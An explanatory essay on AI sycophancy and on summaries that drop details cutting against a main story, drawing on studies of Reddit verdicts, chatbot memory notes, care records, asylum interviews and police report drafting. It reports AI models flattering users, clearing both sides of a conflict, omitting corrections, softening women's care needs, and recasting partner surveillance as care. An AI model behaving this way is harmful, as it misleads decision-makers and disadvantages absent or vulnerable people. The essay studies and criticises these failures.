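Suppose Dana writes down what happened that afternoon from memory and asks a chatbot to turn it into a note for her manager. Near the end, she mentions that she "may have made a joke" about Lee's last presentation. The chatbot could leave out the joke because the mention is short, hedged and not repeated, or because the chatbot tends to favor the user's side.

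Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, or undue agreement with the user. A model should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), counts agreement as sycophancy only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

Sycophancy and a tendency to tell a coherent story would both lead an AI to leave details that weaken Dana's story out of a summary of her note, because hers is the only story in the source. If Dana and Lee each uploaded the same chat, only sycophancy would tilt each summary towards the person who uploaded it. Nobody appears to have run that comparison with summaries, but researchers have run a version of it with verdicts.

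### Clearing both sides

The best-known tests use the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built the ELEPHANT benchmark from 4,000 of these posts and 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for replies that protect the user's self-image too much. GPT-4o graded the models' replies to the advice requests, along with human-written replies.

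| Behaviour in replies to advice requests | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged, indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, which leave the situation as it is | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

Accepting the user's framing is the behaviour closest to summarising. If Dana asks for help with "Lee's bullying" and the model repeats the phrase, it has treated Dana's accusation as fact before reporting any of the messages.

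Half of the forum posts had a top comment that blamed the writer. The models cleared these writers in 42% of cases on average, and individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human commenter replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's "intention to clean up" and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Its reply, as printed, repeats the excuse and never mentions the tree. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their point, so it proves little, but it shows that a model can clear a writer while leaving out a detail that counts against them.

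A top comment is a weak standard for who was right. The revised benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), relies less on top comments because it includes a two-sided test. The test takes conflicts in which the forum cleared the writer, retells each from the other party's side, and asks the model to judge both versions. A model that clears both writers has sided with whoever told the story. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of undue accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. Models cleared both writers in nearly half of the cases, according to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026).

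Some of these double acquittals may be reasonable. The model could answer only "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole", so if it judged that nobody was at fault, it had to clear both sides. Newer kinds of model may do better. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang from early 2026, found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

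ELEPHANT's other measures have a different weakness because they penalise courtesy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments to engage more considerately with the person asking. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. In an experiment with 200 people, readers preferred the considerate versions, even those who thought the person asking was in the wrong. A kind reply could therefore score as sycophantic even if it told Dana that her joke started the quarrel.

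The newest ELEPHANT scores, published in November 2026 by Yang, Zehr and colleagues in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cover three small open models at each stage of training. The models scored between 41.2% and 52.9% when they had only learned to predict text, and between 74.5% and 83.9% once they had also learned from example answers. The next stage, which trains models on people's preferences between answers, changed the scores by 4 points at most, although many researchers blame that stage for high scores. The final versions scored between 74.0% and 86.8%. These scores leave out the two-sided test and average the measures that Isley and colleagues criticise, so part of the rise may be politeness.

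All these studies measure verdicts and advice, not summaries. They show that models often side with the user, but none records which details of a conflict a model repeats.

### Retelling the same conflict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the same narrator and changed how the story was told. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 altered versions of each of 2,939 dilemmas posted on the forum in early 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

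| Change to the dilemma | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a sentence, or change the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retell the story in the third person | 24.3% |

The models' verdicts varied on 8.3% of the unaltered dilemmas when each was judged three times, so the surface changes had no detectable effect. This doesn't show that a summary can safely omit a sentence, because the alterations had to preserve the core of the conflict and so couldn't remove anything as important as Dana's question about her draft.

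The point-of-view result is more relevant because a summary usually changes "I" to "she". Rewriting the accounts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts and tended to move blame from one party to both or neither. A summary might therefore make a quarrel look more mutual even if it kept every detail. This is an inference, because the study did not test summaries and the rewrites also removed the forum's own vocabulary.

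Across all the dilemmas, self-justification increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when his account ended with a question, but blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

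The format of the request mattered more. In a sample of 1,200 texts, the models blamed the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when told to give a verdict first, but 9.2% of the time when given the story without instructions. About a fifth of the replies without instructions gave no verdict, which explains some of the drop. Most people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel don't ask for a verdict, so tests that require one may understate how gently models treat their users.

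### What a chatbot's memory keeps

The closest direct evidence comes from chatbot memory. Some chatbots store short notes about a user and add them to later conversations. Each note is a very small summary that can be compared with the conversation it came from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when a user has argued for a mistaken view and the assistant has corrected it.

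Two language models played the user and the assistant, for up to four turns each, in conversations about science, medicine or the right way to act in an everyday dilemma. Three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, turned these conversations into notes. A model then answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject, given either the notes or the full conversation.

Sycophancy here means switching to the user's wrong answer on a question that the model gets right without any context. For the dilemmas, the "right" answer is an action that crowd workers broadly agreed on. The table shows how often five models made this switch on the dilemmas.

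| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller in science and medicine, where Mem0's notes raised GPT-5.2's rate from 1.5% to 4.3%.

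One of the dilemmas concerns Mauricio, who has a cold and an important work seminar to attend. It shows how a correction gets lost:

1. **Claim.** The user argues that attending work commitments while unwell shows dedication and inspires the team.
2. **Correction.** The assistant acknowledges the good intention but warns about spreading the illness and burning out.
3. **Stored note.** Mem0 records that the user believes attending while unwell shows dedication and resilience. The note contains none of the assistant's warnings.
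4. **Later answer.** A model reads the note, is asked what Mauricio should do, and switches from the right answer to the one that fits the user's view.

The note is accurate, because the user does believe this. Like the summary of Dana's complaint, it would pass a check for false statements. When the researchers replaced it with a summary that included both the user's argument and the assistant's warnings, the model kept the right answer.

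Mem0 probably dropped the correction because it came from the assistant, not because it contradicted the user. On the dilemmas, the sycophancy rate with its notes was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had argued back, so the assistant's words seem to have made little difference. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9%. Mem0 apparently keeps what the user says, so a correction survives if the user repeats it. With Zep's notes, which include some of the assistant's statements, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant argued back.

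What gets lost here depends on who said it, which puts one side at a disadvantage because the corrections come from the other speaker. A summary built around Dana's messages could lose Sam's recollection in the same way, even without any preference for Dana's story.

Summaries that kept both stances worked much better than Mem0's notes. GPT-5.2 was instructed to preserve who said what, and it wrote the summaries at 15 to 25% of the conversation's length, roughly as short as the notes. Sycophancy on the dilemmas fell from 41.0% with the notes to 12.8% with the summaries, still about twice the rate with the full conversation. Accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. Length doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although the summary in the seminar example is longer than the note, at 48 words against 26. In another comparison, summaries of many lengths all produced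 less sycophancy than the notes, and longer ones were not consistently better.

The researchers also tried relabelling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would record them. This halved sycophancy, to 20.3%, but the notes attributed the assistant's corrections to the user. One note described a user who "holds conflicting views". In a record of a quarrel, the same mistake could make Lee's denial appear as doubt on Dana's part.

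Some of the increase from memory may have another cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised undue agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference. Facts about a user may therefore encourage agreement even when no correction is missing.

The memory study used artificial conversations rather than real disputes, and it measured later answers but did not count how many corrections the notes had kept. Still, it shows that what a short record leaves out can change a later judgment, and that a different record of similar length can prevent much of the damage.

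### The person who isn't there

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also classify forms of undue agreement. One is omission, which they define as leaving out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. This definition excludes details left out for other reasons, and discomfort is hard to observe in a language model. In practice, their grader checks whether the user's claim needed a challenge and whether the reply supplied one.

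In one of their examples, a tenant's landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant wants to use several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic reply sympathises and encourages factual reviews, but doesn't mention that using multiple accounts would be deceptive. The better reply accepts the grievance but distinguishes an honest review from fake ones.

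How users ask also matters. Without any profile or earlier conversation, the 14 models agreed too readily with 34.2% of users who were defensive or wanted validation, but with 14.0% of those who invited criticism. Someone who has just had an argument is more likely to be defensive.

The classification also covers the opposite error, *false balance toward absent parties*, in which a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of someone outside the conversation. If Dana pastes in the calendar log, adding "Lee may see this differently" only makes good evidence look doubtful.

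Much of what people say about a quarrel can't be checked. The classification treats a statement such as "My boss yelled at me today" as having a basis in reality unless the claim itself shows signs of distorted thinking. A summary that says "Dana writes that Lee talked over her" is consistent with that approach.

### When balance hides abuse

False balance can do particular harm in accounts of domestic abuse, because neutral wording looks responsible. *When AI Thinks for Humans, Children Die*, from the Safe & Together Institute, which works on domestic abuse, argues that AI can mistake abuse after a separation for "co-parenting conflict". The claim is not a measurement, but it is plausible.

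*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) lists ways in which grammar can hide responsibility. A writer can use the passive voice, leave out the person who acted, turn the act into a noun, or choose a verb that needs no actor. The paper's examples come from news reports of police shootings, and it leaves open whether AI summaries repeat these patterns. An invented account of a relationship shows what they could do:

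- "He read her messages every night and took her keys when she tried to leave."
- "Her messages were read and her keys were taken."
- "The couple had repeated disputes about privacy and going out."

The second version hides who did it. The third also hides what happened and implies that two people took part equally. This softens the account, as "tension on both sides" does, but it loses more, because controlling behaviour is a pattern that a reader can recognise only if the summary shows the same person acting each time.

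No published study appears to have measured whether AI summaries of one-sided accounts keep the details that cut against the main story. The nearest evidence is *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, September 2026), a study that gave six chatbots 1,600 prompts each. The prompts asked for a justification of digital abuse, such as tracking a partner, in the abuser's voice. Four chatbots refused fewer than 1% of them, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

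The researchers then wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim, such as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. When Claude complied, it usually acknowledged the harm first. It then typically recast the behaviour as communication, transparency or care within a committed relationship. This is reframing, because the text still includes the monitoring but presents it as affection.

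The study is limited as evidence about summaries. Its prompts asked for justifications, so it measured refusals and did not test whether the wording was even-handed. The pairs also favoured scenarios in which the chatbots had already complied, so the ratios don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

A one-sided account can also be unfair to the person giving it. *Same violence, different answer*, an August 2026 study by the same team, gave seven models a request in nine languages from a woman who wants help apologising to a partner who wants to track her location. The researchers recorded whether each model wrote the letter and whether it identified the partner's behaviour as controlling. Only two models were reliably protective in every language. The woman's story is that she is at fault, so a model that simply agrees with her takes her partner's side. The demand to track her cuts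 against that story, and a summary could easily reduce it to "a disagreement about trust".

Professionals can bring a one-sided story too, for example when a caseworker who already has a theory asks for a summary. The Safe & Together Institute's *AI Can Make Mother-Blaming Sound Professional* cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that sycophancy drops sharply when a model turns the user's claim into a question before answering. It is safer to ask "What did each parent do?" than "Summarise how the mother failed to cooperate."

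Another approach is to keep abusive messages identifiable. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a tool that does this when summarising long conversations, and groups the summaries by participant. This could preserve who did what, but in Dana's chat the tool might highlight "you're finished" and still omit the question before it. A better summary for both kinds of case would include who acted, what they did and what came just before: "Lee wrote 'you're finished' after Dana asked whether her draft needed more work."

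## Social care notes and asylum interviews

If a summary treats Lee unfairly by leaving out a message, Lee can find it in the chat and point to it. People who deal with the state often have less evidence to check a summary against. A social worker's note can affect whether someone gets help at home or keeps a child, and a caseworker's decision can send an asylum applicant back to the country they fled. In both settings, an official may now read an AI summary of what the person said, and the person may never see that summary.

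### The same record about a man and a woman

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether models summarise the same needs differently depending on whose needs they are. The texts were 200- to 500-word "pen portraits" of 617 older people, in which social workers at a London council described each person's needs.

Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, tidied the spelling of each portrait and then wrote a second version with the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length, apart from gendered words. Llama 3, Google's Gemma, also from 2024, and two older models, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

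The standard was *counterfactual fairness*, which a model meets if changing only the person's gender would not change the probability of any possible output. Two long summaries rarely match word for word, so Rickman compared their tone, themes and word choice.

Two programs scored the tone of each sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Rickman dropped a third program because it scored the source texts themselves differently by gender. Gemma wrote more positively about women on both measures, by 0.007 on one and 0.042 on the other. The differences are small, and the two programs' scores barely agreed in general. A more positive tone is also not necessarily better in a care record, because it can mean that the summary mentions fewer problems.

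The themes show this more directly. Rickman listed words for each theme and counted how often they appeared. The source texts used every word equally often for men and women.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
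| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, or the gap in words about physical appearance. Llama 3 showed no reliable difference between men and women in any theme.

The word counts fit the same pattern. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against 1. It used "despite" more often for women. It also tended to open summaries about women by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which gives no information about her. Llama 3 again showed no reliable difference in any word.

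In one pair, the source described an 84-year-old who lives alone. Gemma's two summaries continued as follows:

- **Man:** "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility"
- **Woman:** "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care"

The woman's version leaves out the lack of a care package. It softens poor mobility to "limitations", and the word "despite" implies that she copes with them. A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

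Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had added a term that the source lacked. Gemma's summaries for men and women therefore differed mostly because it left things out of the women's, not because it invented illnesses for the men.

### What changing one attribute shows

The two notes in each of Rickman's pairs have the same illnesses, wording and order, and differ only in the person's gender. Any consistent difference between their summaries is therefore caused by gender, and not by the position, length or repetition of details in the notes. Comparing summaries about real men and real women would have shown less about the effect of gender, because the two groups may have different illnesses and social workers may write about them differently.

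The counts are the evidence for a gender effect, and the examples only illustrate it, because any one pair could differ by chance. Rickman found the same pattern with about 400 artificial case notes.

Rickman's study changed only gender, so it measures whether summaries soften details differently by gender, not whether they soften details that cut against the main story. A detail such as "poor mobility" in a pen portrait isn't evidence against anyone. A role-swap test would use the same design but change which side a detail helps.

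These details could cut against the main story in a dispute. Suppose the council plans to cut Mrs Smith's care because she is coping, and her daughter objects. The main story in the council's file is then that Mrs Smith copes, and the missing care package and poor mobility are the daughter's best evidence against it. In a March 2025 working paper, Rickman expected summaries to be most useful to staff who don't know a case, for example after a disagreement with a care provider. Those staff are also the least likely to notice that something is missing. But the study can't show whether Gemma would soften these details *more* once they contradicted the council.

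The study also leaves out the disputes in which gender may matter most. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence because swapping the genders would not have produced a comparable situation.

Llama 3's result shows that a model can summarise these records without a measurable gender gap, but it may not hold for other material. Rickman cites earlier work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. Both models are small and old by late 2026 standards, so neither result is a good guide to the products that councils now buy. A council would have to run the test on its own tool and records.

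### AI notes in social work

Many of those products record a conversation, transcribe it and turn the transcript into a note, a list of actions or a formal assessment. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that 85 UK local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Imogen Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that had just published a study of these tools.

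The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on adult social care law. Researchers held 39 interviews from spring to autumn 2025, mostly with social workers but also with managers and outside experts.

Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and several felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. But they had also found errors, which Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, described in a webinar published as CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

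- One note reported signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the passage before filing the note.
- Notes contained misspelled names or the names of the wrong people.
- Some notes referred to children in language that one social worker called "horrific".
- Notes dwelt on the weather or a family's pets when the social worker wanted them to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child.

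The last of these is closest to losing a detail that cuts against the main story. If most of a visit is friendly talk about the dog, the main story is that the family is getting on well, and the arguments are the evidence against it. Bruff did not specify whether the notes left the arguments out or only made them easy to miss.

How carefully social workers checked the notes varied just as much. Some skimmed a note for two minutes before pasting it into the council's system. Others checked line by line, and some took so long that the tool saved them no time. No interviewee thought their own notes still contained errors, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' notes.

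These interviews show that serious errors happen, but they can't show how often, because the participants were few and reported only the errors they had noticed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* also did not set out to measure error rates. Its research questions, written before the interviews, were why councils adopt the tools, how social workers use them and how councils should evaluate them.

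Interviews are also likely to miss omissions in particular. A social worker will notice at once if a note says a mother is suicidal when she never said so. But to notice that the note leaves out her explanation for a missed appointment, the social worker has to remember the explanation. Notes taken at the time would help, but the tool's main attraction is that social workers don't have to take them. Parker similarly thinks low-level gender bias may be harder to spot than a plain error. Each reader of Gemma's summaries would see only the man's version or the woman's.

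The interviews included no comparison with ordinary notes. Social workers writing from memory also leave things out, and Parker accepts that AI notes may be as good or better. Councils can't easily find out whether they are. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Parker adds that buyers have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias.

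### A dictaphone that selects

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council area in Scotland, made the case for the tools at the same webinar. He said that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on administration, and that families trust the records. His council requires social workers to edit every note and take responsibility for it, and expects managers to check it too.

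Morgan compares the tool to a dictaphone and a typist. The comparison is fair for the transcript but fits the summary less well, because a typist types everything on the tape. A model that reduces an hour's conversation to a page has to leave things out, and these can include a qualification the parent made.

Public acceptance of AI summaries seems to depend on a person checking them. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a social care needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary that the social worker checked. The third also used an AI summary but didn't mention a check, and its ratings were much lower on almost every measure of fairness. The checked AI summary scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the process gathered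 enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers presumably imagined a proper check, and the study did not ask how they would feel about one that took two minutes.

### When the recording is gone

A person who disputes a note needs something to compare it with. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, gives the example of a care case that relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts. If the parent replies "I didn't say that" after the audio has been deleted, the court has no recording to check.

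Her example concerns an invented statement, but deleting the recording does as much harm when the note is accurate but incomplete. Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "Some nights I think I can't go on like this. I mean the night shifts. I've asked to change them." A note that she "feels she can't go on" repeats her words but omits the two sentences that explain them, just as the summary of Dana's complaint omitted the question before "you're finished". Dana's manager could still open the chat, but once the recording was deleted after 30 days, the mother would have only her memory to set against an official document.

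Lefley also points out the opposite risk, sometimes called the *liar's dividend*. A parent who did say something damaging can blame the software, knowing nobody can prove otherwise. Keeping the audio would protect honest parents and honest social workers. JUSTICE accepts that storage costs and data protection count against keeping everything, and wants judges, social workers and the people affected to agree on a standard.

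On 20 November, the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for England aimed mainly at councils.

### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum interview does leave a written record. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tested a language model that condenses it for the caseworker who will decide the claim. The results are in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025)

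The tool turns an existing transcript into a short document containing what the model identifies as the main information. Caseworkers in two decision-making units tried it in May and June 2024 and again in September and October. In the first round, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. The tool was still in trials when the Home Office published the results on 29 April 2025. The evaluation recommends dealing with the tool's limitations before a full rollout.

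| Finding | Result | How the Home Office measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review a transcript | 23 minutes less, a saving of 32% | Caseworkers' own logs of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
| Summaries inaccurate or missing information | 9%, removed before use | Technical specialists reviewed every summary |
| Users not fully confident in the summaries | 23% | Survey after the first round, with 26 replies |
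| Users who felt the summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | Same survey |
| Effect on the quality of decisions | None detected | Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions |

The 23% amounts to about six people. Only six caseworkers answered the second survey, so the Home Office left it out.

The 9% is harder to interpret. The Home Office does not separate inaccurate summaries from incomplete ones, or say what was missing and whether it would have helped the applicant. It also does not explain how much had to be missing before a specialist removed a summary. Every summary of a 50-page interview omits something, so the specialists must have judged some omissions acceptable, but the pilot's results do not show which ones.

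The specialists removed the worst summaries before caseworkers saw them, so the other findings, including those on caseworkers' confidence and the quality of their decisions, don't show what would happen without that check. A national service might not be able to pay specialists to compare every summary with its transcript.

The check on decision quality is reassuring but limited. Reviewers upheld similar proportions of decisions from both groups and attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. The Home Office does not report how many decisions the reviewers examined or whether they read the transcripts. A reviewer who sees a well-reasoned refusal has no reason to suspect that an explanation is missing unless they go back to the interview.

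### One answer that can decide a claim

People who flee often have few documents, so an asylum claim may depend on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. Consistency is one of the main things a caseworker can test. If the applicant gives two dates for the same arrest without a good explanation, the caseworker may conclude that the arrest never happened and begin to doubt the rest of the claim.

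In an invented interview, an Iranian woman says early on that the police arrested her in late March 2021. Seventy questions later, she says it was just after New Year. The interviewer asks why she gave two dates, and she answers that New Year in Iran falls in March. A summary could treat her answer in at least four ways.

| Wording in the summary | What became of her explanation |
|---|---|
| "She gave two dates for her arrest: March 2021 and just after New Year." | Omitted |
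| "She gave two dates for her arrest and mentioned a difference in calendars." | Softened |
| "When challenged about the date, she changed her account to the Iranian New Year." | Reframed |
| "The police arrested her in late March 2021, just after the Iranian New Year." | Kept |

The first version contains no false statement, since both dates are in the transcript. It is exactly as long as the last version, so lack of space doesn't explain the loss. To avoid the loss, the model would have to connect three answers, two of them many pages from the third, and use the last to resolve the conflict between the others.

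The details that cut against the main story are harder to identify here than in Dana's chat. The applicant does most of the talking, so the main story in the transcript is that she escaped persecution. The apparent inconsistency cuts against that story, and her explanation restores it. A model that made everything into one coherent account might drop both, which would do her no harm and might even help an applicant whose story really was inconsistent. She is worst off if the summary keeps the inconsistency and drops the explanation. That could easily happen if the model gives more weight to a conflict between dates than to a remark about calendars. The Home Office published nothing that would show how often this happens.

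### Whether the caseworker reads the transcript

The legal objection to these summaries rests on two principles of British public law, that officials must take relevant evidence into account and that people must have a fair chance to answer the points against them. The explanation about New Year is plainly relevant, so a refusal by a caseworker who never read it could be challenged. The refusal would also be unfair because the applicant could not answer an inconsistency that existed only in a summary she had not seen. The Home Office's evaluation does not mention any stage at which applicants see or correct the summary, whereas parties who use the American Arbitration Association's service can edit theirs.

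The government replies that caseworkers still have to consider all the evidence. The Home Office describes the summary as an aid that replaces no part of the process, and says caseworkers cannot decide a claim from it alone. None of the caseworkers it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. If caseworkers all read the full transcript carefully, they will see the woman's explanation even if the summary omits it.

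The time saved makes this harder to take for granted. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Caseworkers said that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about, so they may have read faster because they knew what to expect. They may also have skimmed. The evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations, because it relies on the caseworkers' own logs and did not record how much of each transcript they read.

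Careful reading may not fully undo the effect of a misleading summary either. The students in Simon and colleagues' libel experiment could look back at the case, but their ratings still shifted towards one side. A caseworker who first reads "she gave two dates for her arrest" might then see the remark about calendars as an excuse. Nobody has tested this with asylum caseworkers, and their impression that a summary did not influence them is weak evidence that it didn't.

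References to the transcript would help. The pilot's summaries had none because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said the lack of references limited the time they saved. If the summary gave question numbers beside both dates, a caseworker could look up the second date in the transcript and find the explanation right after it. References would not help with a subject the summary left out altogether.

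The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults in the UK, now attaches an AI summary to every referral it receives. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, puts the volume at 1,200 cases a month and found no published accuracy figure, whereas the Home Office did publish a rejection rate. Many referrals come from employers who have already concluded that the worker did something wrong, so the worker's own account may be a small part of the file the model summarises.

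## Police reports and witness statements

A police report is often the only official account of an arrest, and prosecutors and judges rely on it to decide charges and bail. Its main story is usually that the suspect did what the officer arrested them for. Details that suggest innocence or a less serious offence cut against this story, and a summary that leaves one out could contribute to a wrongful conviction.

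AI software now drafts some police reports. The best-known product is Draft One from Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police.

### From recording to report

Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, describe how Axon's system works. Most of them work for Axon, and they reported that 326 police agencies were piloting it. An officer produces a report in six steps:

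1. The officer chooses a body-camera recording and enters the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge. These entries play no part in the draft, so they can't steer it towards a particular offence.
2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the first person, as if the officer had written it.
4. Where the transcript lacks something, the model leaves a placeholder for the officer to fill in. The software won't continue until the officer has edited every placeholder.
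5. The officer corrects the draft and signs it.
6. The officer submits the report or copies the text into another records system.

EFF, a US digital rights group, studied Axon's manuals and public records from police departments. It found that Axon's tool ignores the video and that the first draft disappears once the officer closes the window. It also found that officers can quickly delete the placeholders, and that a bug let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

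Axon's report-drafting tool used GPT-4 in 2024, according to *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Axon adds its own instructions about what a good report should include and leave out. Stanley argues that Axon should publish them. A defence lawyer who can't read them can't know what Axon instructed the model to omit.

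### Where a detail can disappear

In the following invented arrest, an officer stops a man in a stolen car and arrests him for the theft and for resisting.

| Stage | What happens | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The man stands still while the officer shouts "stop resisting" | "I told him to stop resisting" |
| Transcript | A siren passes as he says "My brother lent me the car" | Nothing |
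| Draft | He says "yeah" to show he is listening while the officer explains that the car is stolen | "He agreed that the car was stolen" |
| Officer's review | The officer remembers that he held out his hands for the cuffs, but no placeholder asks about it | Nothing |

The first problem is that audio can't capture a silent action. In KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, Rebecca Baum, a prosecutor in San Mateo County, points out that the audio misses injuries, signs of intoxication and how a witness behaves. She wants officers to stay closely involved in the writing so that they don't leave out information suggesting a person is innocent.

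Some officers now describe aloud what they see so that the microphone picks it up. Wendy Venegas, an officer in East Palo Alto, gave KQED the example of a bloody knife on the floor. This fills some gaps, but the officer chooses what to describe and may not think to mention that a suspect is standing still. ACLU research has found officers shouting "stop resisting" at people who were complying. Axon's Noah Spitzer-Williams called this a "real concern" but did not believe Draft One would make it worse.

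Speech recognition can also lose what a suspect says. Stanley cites customers who found that Draft One did worse in loud places and with long interviews. He also cites studies in which speech recognition made many more errors with African American English. The officer wears the microphone, so the transcript probably captures the officer's words better than anyone else's. When Venegas used the tool after a call where she had spoken Spanish, the draft confused who was speaking and who was related to whom. She found these mistakes easy to correct, but she had been there and knew the correct details.

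The draft then turns the transcript into a story told by the officer. A first-person report puts the officer's account in the order of the events, while the suspect's explanation may appear only near the end or as a reply to a question. In Pennington and Hastie's jury experiment, presenting evidence in the order of the events helped whichever side did it. Small changes in wording can matter as much as order. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts a man who reached "toward" his waistband with one who reached "into" it, which sounds like he was going for a gun.

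The officer's review is the last chance to restore a missing detail, but it is better at catching false additions than omissions. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the draft report said the officer had turned into a frog. Anyone who reads that sentence will remove it, but an omitted detail gives the officer nothing to notice. A placeholder can mark the gap only if the model can tell from the transcript that something is missing, and nothing in the transcript of the hypothetical arrest suggests that the man held out his hands.

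Axon also lets departments add absurd decoy sentences, for example about a flying squirrel, to check that officers read the draft. Most departments said they wouldn't use them, according to Axon's chief executive. An officer who catches every decoy might still miss an omission.

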